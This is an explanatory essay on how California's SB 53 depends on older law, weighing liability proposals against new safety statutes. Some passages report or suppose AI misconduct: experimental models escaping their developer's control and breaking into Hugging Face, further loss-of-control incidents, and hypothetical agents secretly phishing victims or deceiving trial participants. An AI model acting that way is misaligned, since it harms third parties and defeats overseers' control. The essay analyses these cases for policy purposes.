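# The existing laws that AI safety rules depend on

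## What an AI safety rule borrows from older law

An AI safety law is a statute meant to prevent large-scale harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most such laws date from 2024 or later. Two of the best known are the European Union's AI Act, which has a chapter on general-purpose models, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, almost always called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credit it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

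SB 53 doesn't create a court or a new team of investigators, and it gives no one the power to demand documents. It contains almost no procedure for cases in which the state seeks a penalty from a developer (the company that trains a model), and it doesn't define what it means for one company to control another. Lawyers using the act have to find these things in statutes on companies, state departments, court procedure and employment, one of which dates from 1945. A supporting law is an older body of law that a safety statute needs in order to work. Section 5 of SB 53 adds the new duties to whatever other law already requires and leaves existing rights and remedies alone, so California's legislators plainly expected the act and its supporting laws to operate together.

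### Damages and penalties

When a company hurts someone, the usual claim is negligence. The injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. For some activities and products, the law applies strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. A person who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however strong the cage was, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it ran its factory well. Under either rule, the money goes to the person who was harmed, and there is generally no claim without harm.

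A civil penalty is money that a court orders a company to pay the state for breaking a rule, whether or not the breach hurt anybody. It resembles a criminal fine, but the case follows the rules for ordinary lawsuits, so nobody goes to prison and the state does not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Governments often use civil penalties where waiting until someone is hurt would defeat the purpose of the rule, as with pollution permits.

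SB 53 enforces its safety duties only through civil penalties. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the act imposes no "downstream liability", meaning that nothing in it makes a developer compensate the people its model harms. The act's opening findings say that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. This is the language of negligence law, and an injured person's lawyer would probably quote it in court. But a finding explains why a legislature acted and does not by itself give anyone a claim, so a person injured by a frontier model in California still has to rely on negligence and on product liability, which makes a maker pay for harm from a defective product.

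### Six questions about a legal duty

A legal duty has force only if somebody can make the company perform it. Six questions test whether anybody can:

1. Whom does the duty cover?
2. What triggers it?
3. Who can find out about a breach?
4. Who can bring a case?
5. What can a court order as a remedy?
6. Does the duty reach a company abroad?

A duty is unenforceable if at least one of these questions has no working answer. An answer doesn't work if, for example, the statute names an enforcer who has no staff or sets a penalty too small for a company to notice. Unenforceable duties can still do some good, because companies obey plenty of rules out of habit, for their reputation, or because they fear something stricter. This test is about whether a duty can be enforced against a company that decides not to obey it.

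SB 53's central requirement is that a large frontier developer write a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework", post it prominently on its website, put it into effect and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, the resulting protective measures, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), and the risks from models the developer uses internally.

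### Whom the duty covers

The framework duty applies only to developers that meet two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take to that scale. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, and so subject to the framework duty, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a legislative staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

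The word "affiliates" brings in company law, the rules on how companies are formed, owned and run. It matters because a business can split itself into many legal persons. Suppose a parent company with $10 billion in revenue puts its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that earns $50 million. Without an affiliation rule, the laboratory would fall far below the threshold. SB 53 prevents this by counting as an affiliate any person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The wording closely follows a definition that California enacted in 1975, which Justia's *CA Corp Code § 150* (2023) reproduces.

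SB 53 does not define "control", however, and California company law gives the word two meanings. The general definition, in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, is the power to direct a company's management and policies. For three listed sections of the code, control means owning more than half of the voting power. An investor with 40% of the votes and the practical ability to choose the board would meet the general definition but not the narrower one. A court would probably start from the general definition, since the other applies only to the listed sections, but SB 53 contains no cross-reference that resolves this. The difference could matter a good deal for a young laboratory with one dominant investor, though not for the handful of developers with billions in revenue of their own.

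A more practical weakness of the computing threshold is that the evidence is in the developer's own records. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify them. The department can only recommend changes, and legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the state's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

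### What triggers it

SB 53's framework duty applies once a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, even if no accident has occurred. The company breaches it by failing to publish a compliant framework or by failing to follow the one it published. The law's separate duty to report incidents applies only after an event of a defined kind. When OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state's position was that the event fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

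How enforceable the rule is depends on how the developer drafts its framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards, only an explanation of whether and how the company manages the risks. If a framework commits the company to run a named test before every release, and to delay the release when the result passes a stated score, a breach can be tied to a specific day, but a commitment to consider suitable safeguards is almost impossible to break. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state therefore enforces a rule that the company wrote and may rewrite, and the main pressure against a vague or weakened framework is that everybody can read it.

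SB 53 relies partly on criminal law to define the risks that a framework must address. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. California's penal law already defines those four crimes, so the legislature did not have to write new definitions. The existing definitions do not fit AI perfectly. Theft, for instance, normally requires an intention to keep what one takes, and the act contains no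 instruction about what state of mind to assume when the actor is software.

### Who can find out about a breach

Anyone can check whether a company has a framework, but mostly only insiders can see whether the company follows it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

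A California attorney general who suspects a violation of SB 53 has more investigative powers than the law's own text suggests, because the state gives its department heads general powers of investigation. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11180*, the head of each state department can investigate and prosecute matters within the department's jurisdiction. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181*, they can inspect records, put written questions to a company, and issue subpoenas, which are formal demands for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. The attorney general has these powers as head of the state's Department of Justice.

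The leading case on the California attorney general's power to demand documents before filing a lawsuit is the state Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). While investigating the concrete block industry for breaches of competition law, the attorney general demanded about fifteen months of documents from a manufacturer called Rocklite, which argued that a lawsuit had to be on file first. The court disagreed and compared the power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion of a violation "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not" happening. The limits are modest: the agency must have authority over the subject, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A corporation cannot refuse by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination. Because the attorney general enforces SB 53, the same reasoning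 should cover a demand for the test records behind a safety framework.

Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also describes wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta wants more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

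A subpoena can only produce records that already exist. If a developer never ran a test that its framework promised, the missing record is good evidence of a breach. If the developer ran the test badly, the state needs people with the expertise to recognize that. Ziosi and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the act, still conclude that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluating models. Bills that Newsom signed in September 2026 may help. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes how they provide for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says only that outside audits "may become" a larger part of compliance.

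Employment law is the other route to inside information. Before SB 53, California's Labor Code barred employers from silencing or retaliating against employees who report suspected violations of law, and required the attorney general to run a hotline for such reports. SB 53 adds whistleblower rules for some of a developer's staff.

### Who can bring a case

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, whereas much of California law lets more parties sue. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business misconduct, several kinds of local prosecutor can sue, and so can a person who has lost money or property, according to a guide from the California Department of Justice. If the attorney general lacks the staff, evidence or will to seek SB 53's penalty, no city, rival company or member of the public can sue instead. Having a single enforcer spares developers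 multiple inconsistent lawsuits, but it also makes enforcement depend on one elected official's priorities.

To bring a penalty case under SB 53, the attorney general relies on civil procedure, the rules for noncriminal lawsuits. These rules govern how to start a case, notify the other side, exchange evidence and collect after winning. SB 53 contains almost none of them. It also doesn't set a standard of proof, so California's general rule for civil cases applies, and the attorney general has to show that a breach more likely than not occurred.

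In Rocklite, the attorney general had the power to demand the company's documents but lost because the state's agents had not followed these rules. After the company ignored the subpoena and two court orders, a judge held it in contempt, fined it $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it produced the documents. The California Supreme Court threw out the contempt ruling and the penalties. The agents had handed the subpoena to a sales manager and left a later order with an office manager, without the required notice that they were serving the corporation through that person. Under the current rule, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 11184*, a department serves a subpoena in the same way as a court summons.

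### What a court can order

The penalty depends on the violation's severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. For a developer at the $500 million threshold, that cap is 0.2% of annual revenue. For one with $50 billion a year, it is about 0.002%, like a $2 fine for a person who earns $100,000. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, which would have been 0.02% of the larger firm's revenue. Maximum fines under the EU AI Act instead rise with a company's worldwide turnover.

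SB 53 sets its penalty per violation but does not define how to count violations. If a court treated each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, the penalty for a year could reach $365 million, which is 73% of revenue for a developer at the law's revenue threshold and 0.73% for one with revenue of $50 billion. If it treated the whole year as one violation, the cap would stay at $1 million. Until a court decides, a large developer can reasonably regard the penalty as trivial and the publicity of losing as the main harm.

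The penalty section also provides only for monetary penalties. An order to follow the framework, or to stop using a model until the company has done the promised tests, would need to be based on another law.

A smaller frontier developer, one that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million, does not need a framework. It must still publish a basic transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only *large* frontier developers, so unless another statute provides a remedy, the smaller developer's duties are unenforceable in the sense defined above.

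### Whether it reaches a company abroad

SB 53 does not limit the framework duty to companies based in California, and its revenue test is not confined to sales in the state. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' writing, California will probably apply the act to companies that sell AI products there, as it applies other laws to businesses with "sufficient contacts" with the state. The phrase refers to a US constitutional rule that a state court can bind an outside company only if the company has dealt with the state deliberately enough to make a lawsuit there fair. A foreign developer that sells subscriptions to Californians would probably meet that standard. It is harder to argue that a foreign developer meets it if the developer only posts an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on a public website.

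Even with jurisdiction over a foreign developer, the attorney general would still have to serve papers abroad, often under a treaty, and collect the penalty. Collection is likely to be the main obstacle, since courts in many countries have traditionally refused to enforce another government's fines. If the developer has an office, bank account or paying customers in the United States, the state can seek payment from those sources. If the developer has no American assets, California may never collect on a judgment, and the duty to publish a framework and follow it would then be unenforceable, however clear the breach.

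## The case for relying on existing law and on liability

SB 53's gaps could be a reason to write a stronger safety statute, or to stop writing statutes about AI models and rely directly on older law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favors the second approach and thinks older law already answers many of the fears about AI. The law professor Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also favors it and expects general rules to outlast any statute about a particular technology. Another law professor, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also wants to govern AI mainly through lawsuits, but under stricter rules than courts now apply. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation for civil wrongs such as negligence and assault.

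### Harms that general law already covers

General law applies to a kind of conduct or harm, whatever technology is involved. A salesman who lies about a product commits fraud whether he uses a letter, a phone call or a chatbot. In *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, Willems quotes the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

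The Cato Institute lists fraud, discrimination, and misconduct in finance and the professions among the harms that existing law already addresses. When the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerages, issued a notice on AI, it added no new duties and pointed firms to the rules they already had to follow. Judges needed no AI statute to punish lawyers for filing briefs that cited court cases invented by a chatbot.

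Dickinson adds defamation and physical injury. Defamation law has never required the defendant to have written the false words. In a 1983 Georgia case, a phone company faced libel liability because its directory printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, a developer can be liable if a defective design causes its model to accuse someone falsely, or if the developer learns of the accusation and keeps publishing it.

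Physical injury is harder, as Dickinson concedes. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to say which choice in its design or training was the mistake. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, impose strict liability, or infer carelessness from the kind of accident, as an English court did in 1863 when a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a pedestrian. A federal court did something similar in 2013, when it let a case about sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify a precise software bug.

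Dickinson thinks several of these solutions could work and doesn't choose among them. That is reasonable for a scholar, but it leaves a developer unsure what it will owe, and under one of the solutions the victim gets nothing. Some opponents of new AI laws would also narrow the options. Illinois legislators are considering the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, which would treat chatbots as products for the purpose of strict liability. The trade group NetChoice opposed the bill in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026), arguing that the state's fraud and negligence laws are enough and that the bill's core error is calling AI systems "products". Dickinson, by contrast, counts product liability among the main reasons that no new law is necessary.

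### Why statutes about one technology age badly

Dickinson's best example is the elevator. Courts at first handled elevator accidents by asking whether the owner had taken adequate care. Legislatures then added detailed rules. In many states nobody under 18 could operate an elevator that traveled faster than 200 feet per minute, and Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Those rules became obsolete once passengers could press the buttons themselves, while the duty to take care applies as easily to a modern elevator as to an old one.

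Dickinson gives several reasons to expect the same with AI. Legislators can't know how a technology will develop or what people will want from it, and once they write a guess into law, it's slow to change. Enforcers may also use broad new powers selectively. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, was first aimed at people who broke into sensitive computers. A 1996 amendment extended it to nearly every computer on the internet. Because the act also punishes people who exceed their authorized access, prosecutors and employers could plausibly apply it to a worker who broke company policy by checking personal email. The Supreme Court didn't reject that reading until 2021, when it ruled six to three in the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons.

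The hacking law helps Dickinson's argument less than it first appears to. The courts, which he wants to rely on, took 35 years to settle what the act meant. Much of what people call existing law also consists of statutes that earlier legislatures wrote about earlier technologies, and the hacking law is now one that prosecutors would use when an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers. In a discussion published alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, sees a plausible case for using the act that way but thinks courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility.

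SB 53 does have the weakness Dickinson describes. LawAI expects that, as training becomes more efficient, models below the act's computing threshold will be more capable than today's best. LawAI wants to strengthen the act rather than repeal it. It recommends that incident reporting cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size, and that a state agency be able to add new kinds of reportable incident without a new law. Better drafting can therefore keep the act from going out of date as quickly, although Dickinson distrusts giving an agency the power to update rules.

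Dickinson's distrust comes largely from the theory of regulatory capture, the idea that an industry tends to gain control of the bodies that regulate it. Companies care a lot about the rules for their own business and know things that officials don't, while each voter has little at stake. In his account of California's 2018 privacy law, legislators hurried to pass a bill before voters could approve a tougher ballot measure, and relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. He acknowledges that the law still gave users meaningful new rights.

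Courts are harder to capture in this way, because a judge doesn't depend on one industry for information and hears from both sides of a dispute that has already happened. But a company that faces many lawsuits can still influence precedent by settling the cases it expects to lose before a court rules against it.

### Regulating uses instead of models

A related argument is that the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the model itself. A general-purpose model can explain tax rules, screen job applicants or help plan a chemistry experiment. The risks of these uses differ so much that a single rule for the model will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Banks, hospitals and employers already have regulators who know their work.

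Willems applies the idea to dangerous chemistry. Making a poison takes materials, equipment and access to a laboratory as well as information. A university can review purchases and supervise experiments, and American chemical suppliers must already report suspicious orders for certain substances used to make illegal drugs. These controls work even if the chemist used an open-weight model that nobody can recall, or one from a foreign company that ignores American law.

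The weakness of controls on materials is that most laboratory equipment and many chemicals have legitimate uses. To catch a dangerous project early, someone may have to connect purchases, laboratory visits and technical questions that each look harmless alone. Willems fears that people who don't trust the controls on models will end up monitoring the models' users, and suggests that this alone may justify narrow AI regulation now. Controls on materials also do nothing about an AI agent that attacks computers over the internet. When a developer is testing its own agent, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, there is no outside user or regulated industry to supervise.

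The Cato Institute concedes that old rules can fit AI badly, but it worries mainly that they will be too strict. It says federal transport rules may need amending for self-driving vehicles, and it warns that agencies could interpret their own regulations too aggressively. It proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which officials suspend some rules for a limited time to see whether they are still useful. It says much less about whether older law requires too little.

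### Weil's argument for liability

Weil starts from what economists call an externality. A developer and its customers receive most of the benefits of a powerful model, while strangers bear much of the risk. Customers who dislike a product can switch to a competitor, but people who have never used the model can't put that pressure on the developer. If the developer has to pay for the harm its model does to strangers, it has a financial reason to prevent that harm.

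Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to decide in advance how much safety to demand, so a legislature split between people who expect catastrophe and people who expect very little harm will struggle to write the rule. Under liability, developers pay damages only after harm occurs, so a developer that is right to think its model safe will pay little, and nobody has to settle the disagreement first.

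The developer also knows more than any regulator about which precautions would work. A rule that requires five tests gives the developer little reason to invent a sixth, but a developer that must pay for whatever goes wrong has reason to look for cheap ways to reduce the danger, including ones no official has thought of, such as a different design or a long internal trial before release.

Weil argues that negligence doesn't achieve this because courts ask narrow questions about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects that courts will likewise ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system that nobody knows how to make reliably safe. A company that followed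 every standard practice could therefore cause great harm without owing damages.

Weil (2025) told Rhode Island legislators in written testimony that product liability would add little. A design is usually defective only if the maker could have made the product safer without raising its price or reducing its performance too much, so liability also depends on what precautions were available. Weil therefore wants strict liability, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to two activities already subject to it, blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

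### When a model does what would be a crime in a person

The bill that Weil helped to design in Rhode Island is narrower than the tiger comparison suggests. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), a developer would have to pay for an injury, however careful it had been, if:

1. the injured person was not a user of the model;
2. the model caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind did it; and
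3. neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Weil illustrates this with a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and hides this from the user. Today a victim would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Under the bill, the victim would instead have to show that a person who did the same thing would be liable, and that the user had no reason to expect the agent to do it.

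Many torts and crimes require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. Under the bill, if a person acting as the model did would have had the required state of mind, the jury must presume that the model had it too, unless the evidence persuades them otherwise. The developer may not argue that AI systems can't have mental states. It does have a defense if the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job, or if the model merely performed badly in a way that would not be wrongful in a person. For example, a developer would not be liable for a model that missed a tumor that a competent doctor would also have missed.

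The developer would therefore be like an employer, who generally pays for wrongs that employees commit at work even if the employer supervised them well. This makes the bill easier to defend, because courts have long experience judging whether a person behaved wrongfully.

The third condition excludes much of the harm that safety statutes address. If a terrorist uses a model to build a weapon, the user intended the harm, so the bill doesn't apply and the victims must rely on negligence and product liability. Expert help with weapons is one of the main risks that SB 53 requires developers to address. The condition could also narrow the bill's coverage over time, since the better known a kind of misbehavior becomes, the easier it is to argue that the user should have anticipated it. A developer testing its own model is presumably also the user, so it could escape strict liability by arguing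 that it should have anticipated the harm, though that would come close to admitting negligence.

The bill's definitions limit it in two further ways. First, it covers only models trained above the same computing threshold as SB 53's, at a cost of more than $100 million, and copies of those models, including modified ones. A victim's rights would therefore depend on facts in the developer's records and on the kind of numerical threshold that Dickinson expects to become outdated. Second, the injury must count as harm in an ordinary negligence case. Negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial loss, so the developer in Weil's phishing example might argue that the bill doesn't cover victims who lost only money.

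Rhode Island's House version went to the Judiciary Committee on January 29, 2025, and the Senate version, S 358, was still in committee that June. According to the summary in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), New York's A8833 is very similar, with strict liability toward non-users, the same presumption about mental states and the same two defenses. Its last recorded action is a referral to the Assembly's science and technology committee on January 7, 2026.

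New Jersey's A5090, the *GAI Accountability Act* (2026), also compares the model's conduct with a human crime, but it wouldn't compensate anyone. It would let the state's attorney general seek a civil penalty of $20,000 per violation when a company fails to prevent its generative AI platform from doing something that would be murder, assault, theft by deception or extortion, or one of certain crimes against children if a person did it. The bill has no computing threshold. It also covers information that helps a user commit one of those crimes, unless similar information is publicly available elsewhere, so it reaches some of the misuse that Rhode Island's bill leaves out. A company would have a defense if it made reasonable efforts to prevent the violation, which makes the bill closer to negligence than to strict liability. The bill's last recorded step was referral to an Assembly committee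 on May 14, 2026.

### Harm too large to compensate

No company could pay the damages for a catastrophe that kills millions of people, and once damages exceed what a company owns, increasing them further does not add to the threat. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil treats this as the central problem because he thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters of that size.

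His answer is to award damages for the risk of a disaster before one happens. When a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't recruit enough participants honestly, and deceives or pressures people into joining. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that gives each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

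That is 200 times the ordinary compensation. Weil admits that courts are reluctant to approve such multiples and normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Legislatures could change those rules, and he thinks state courts could too.

The 0.2% estimate is the bigger difficulty because the damages are proportional to it. Each participant would get $2 million if the jury chose 0.02%, and $200 million if it chose 2%. Weil's first argument, that liability avoids the dispute about how dangerous AI is, holds for ordinary injuries, but for catastrophes his proposal requires a jury to settle that dispute. He replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes it later than a regulator would, after a particular system has failed in a particular way. Expert witnesses would then have more evidence than legislators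 have today, but probably not enough to tell 0.02% from 2%.

The method also fails if no smaller accident comes before a catastrophe. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that developers would then have too little incentive to prevent the catastrophe. He also favors compulsory insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, which would make a developer pay for risk as soon as it deploys the model.

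### Victims without a contract, and slow courts

Software companies usually disclaim liability in the terms that customers accept. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products long ago but still largely uphold them for software. A bystander has accepted no terms and has no contract to sue on. Both Dickinson and Weil rely on tort law because it doesn't require a contract. However, tort law has gaps in its protection against economic and emotional injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to keep negligence but extend it to those injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

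Courts are also slow. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had formed an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in February 2024. More than a year later, a judge had decided only that his mother's lawsuit could go ahead. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), an essay by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, argues that judges lack technical expertise, that norms for AI are still forming, and that dozens of state laws would burden small companies most.

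Dickinson argues that legislatures and agencies are slow too, and that they act with less information than courts because they have no concrete case in front of them. Weil wants legislatures to write the liability rule now, so that companies expect to pay and change their behavior before any verdict. Under strict liability, judges also wouldn't need to decide what counts as reasonable care in training a model, and companies would pay for the harm they cause instead of running a separate compliance program in each state. But a legislature that enacts strict liability is open to the same lobbying that Dickinson describes, as NetChoice's campaign in Illinois shows, so Weil's proposal offers less protection from capture than leaving the rule to courts.

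Other tort scholars would not apply strict liability to all AI. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey 2026) proposes different rules for different applications and harms. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue 2026) gives the example of an AI financial adviser whose customers lose money when markets fall. The developer can't prevent that loss, and no insurer can spread it, because it affects all the customers at once. The Rhode Island bill would mostly avoid this problem, since the adviser's customers are users and a falling market isn't a wrong by the model.

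### What each view needs from the older law

Relying on existing general law assumes that courts will apply it to developers as well as to the people and businesses that use their models. Victims must be able to learn that a model was involved and get evidence from the company's records. Courts must also rule early enough to influence how companies build models, and the harms must be small enough to compensate afterward. Fraud and car accidents mostly meet these conditions. A stolen model, or one that evades its developer's control without hurting anybody, does not, because a claim for compensation generally requires an injury.

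Weil can accept that the older law is inadequate today, if legislatures or courts are willing to change it. His approach also depends on smaller failures coming before large ones, on victims being able to trace an injury to a particular model, and on the developer having assets that a court can reach. He concedes that liability does little about election interference, races between companies, or governments that run AI themselves, and that a foreign developer with no local assets may never pay. He thinks open-weight release may require some direct regulation.

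## The case for safety statutes and new institutions

Supporters of safety statutes think injury lawsuits come too late for the worst AI harms and give courts and officials too little information about the rest. They want developers to disclose how they manage risk, and the state to check this, before anyone gets hurt. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks even good rules will fail unless governments first build the registers and licensing systems that enforcement depends on.

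### What outsiders can't see

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that frontier models are harder for outsiders to study than older technologies that companies also developed in private. A regulator can buy a car and crash it. Engineers can take a medical device apart and use published science to predict how it will behave, and an inventor who wants a patent has to explain publicly how the invention works. With a frontier model, trade secret law and confidentiality agreements protect the design, universities can't afford to train a copy, and nobody has the science to predict which abilities a larger model will have. Outsiders can ask a released model questions, but they can't tell how often real users ask the same ones, which filters affected the answers, or whether the developer has changed the model since.

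California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its testing that summer, when experimental models escaped its control and broke into Hugging Face and other systems. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the company has since admitted to 79 more incidents in which it lost control of a model or a model got into an outside network. Existing law let the state sue, but only months after the break-ins, and the count of other incidents came from the company itself.

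### Trust but verify

The best-developed design for a statute that acts earlier is "trust but verify". Experts whom Newsom convened in 2024 first outlined it, and Ziosi and colleagues worked it out in detail for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in November 2026. They start from the problem that legislators who regulate AI before they understand it may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for good evidence leaves the public exposed.

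The design is meant to produce that evidence. The developer, which has most of the expertise, decides how to manage its risks. It must then disclose its methods and its evidence that they work. Public bodies check those claims, and legislators use the findings to write the next law.

SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, since legislators cut independent audits from it. Ziosi and colleagues treat it as a first step. They think California's early choices, such as which companies the rules cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

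New York and Illinois have enacted laws of the same type as California's SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025 differs from SB 53 mainly in its deadline, its penalty for repeat violations and its new oversight office.

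| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | Publish information about safety protocols; report safety incidents |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
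| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's higher penalty, $3 million, is still only 0.006% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The office may matter more, because staff whose job is to assess developers can notice a weak safety protocol before a scandal exposes it.

### A bill that sets limits

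On December 7, 2026, Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would go beyond disclosure. According to Focal News, leading developers would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

The bill would also restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would cap the share of computing power a company can devote to this work and make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

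Under SB 53 a developer writes its own safety rules, but this bill would have the state set two of them and apply both to internal models. Dickinson objects that numbers in statutes go out of date. That objection is weaker when officials can change the numbers four times a year, though he distrusts giving agencies that power. The cap also needs a workable definition. If an AI agent fixes a bug in the software that trains the next model, the developer could call that ordinary engineering, and the evaluators would have to decide from the company's own records. Becker said the bill would cover the five labs moving fastest, which he didn't name, and that the cost of evaluation was still uncertain.

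Other proposals made at the same time include the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. None of these proposals is law. California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent, so a bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in 2028 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

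### Registers of models and agents

Hadfield argues that people debating which rules to write skip the earlier step of building the legal infrastructure that courts and regulators depend on. By legal infrastructure she means the institutions and processes that produce rules and put them into effect. Much of it is so familiar that people forget it. Tax offices use land registers to find out who owes tax on a field, and banks use them to check who owns a house before lending against it. Anyone who wants to sue a company can find its legal name and an address for the papers in a company register. Cars, pesticides and medical devices have registers too. The United States has no register for AI models, although China registers algorithms and chatbots.

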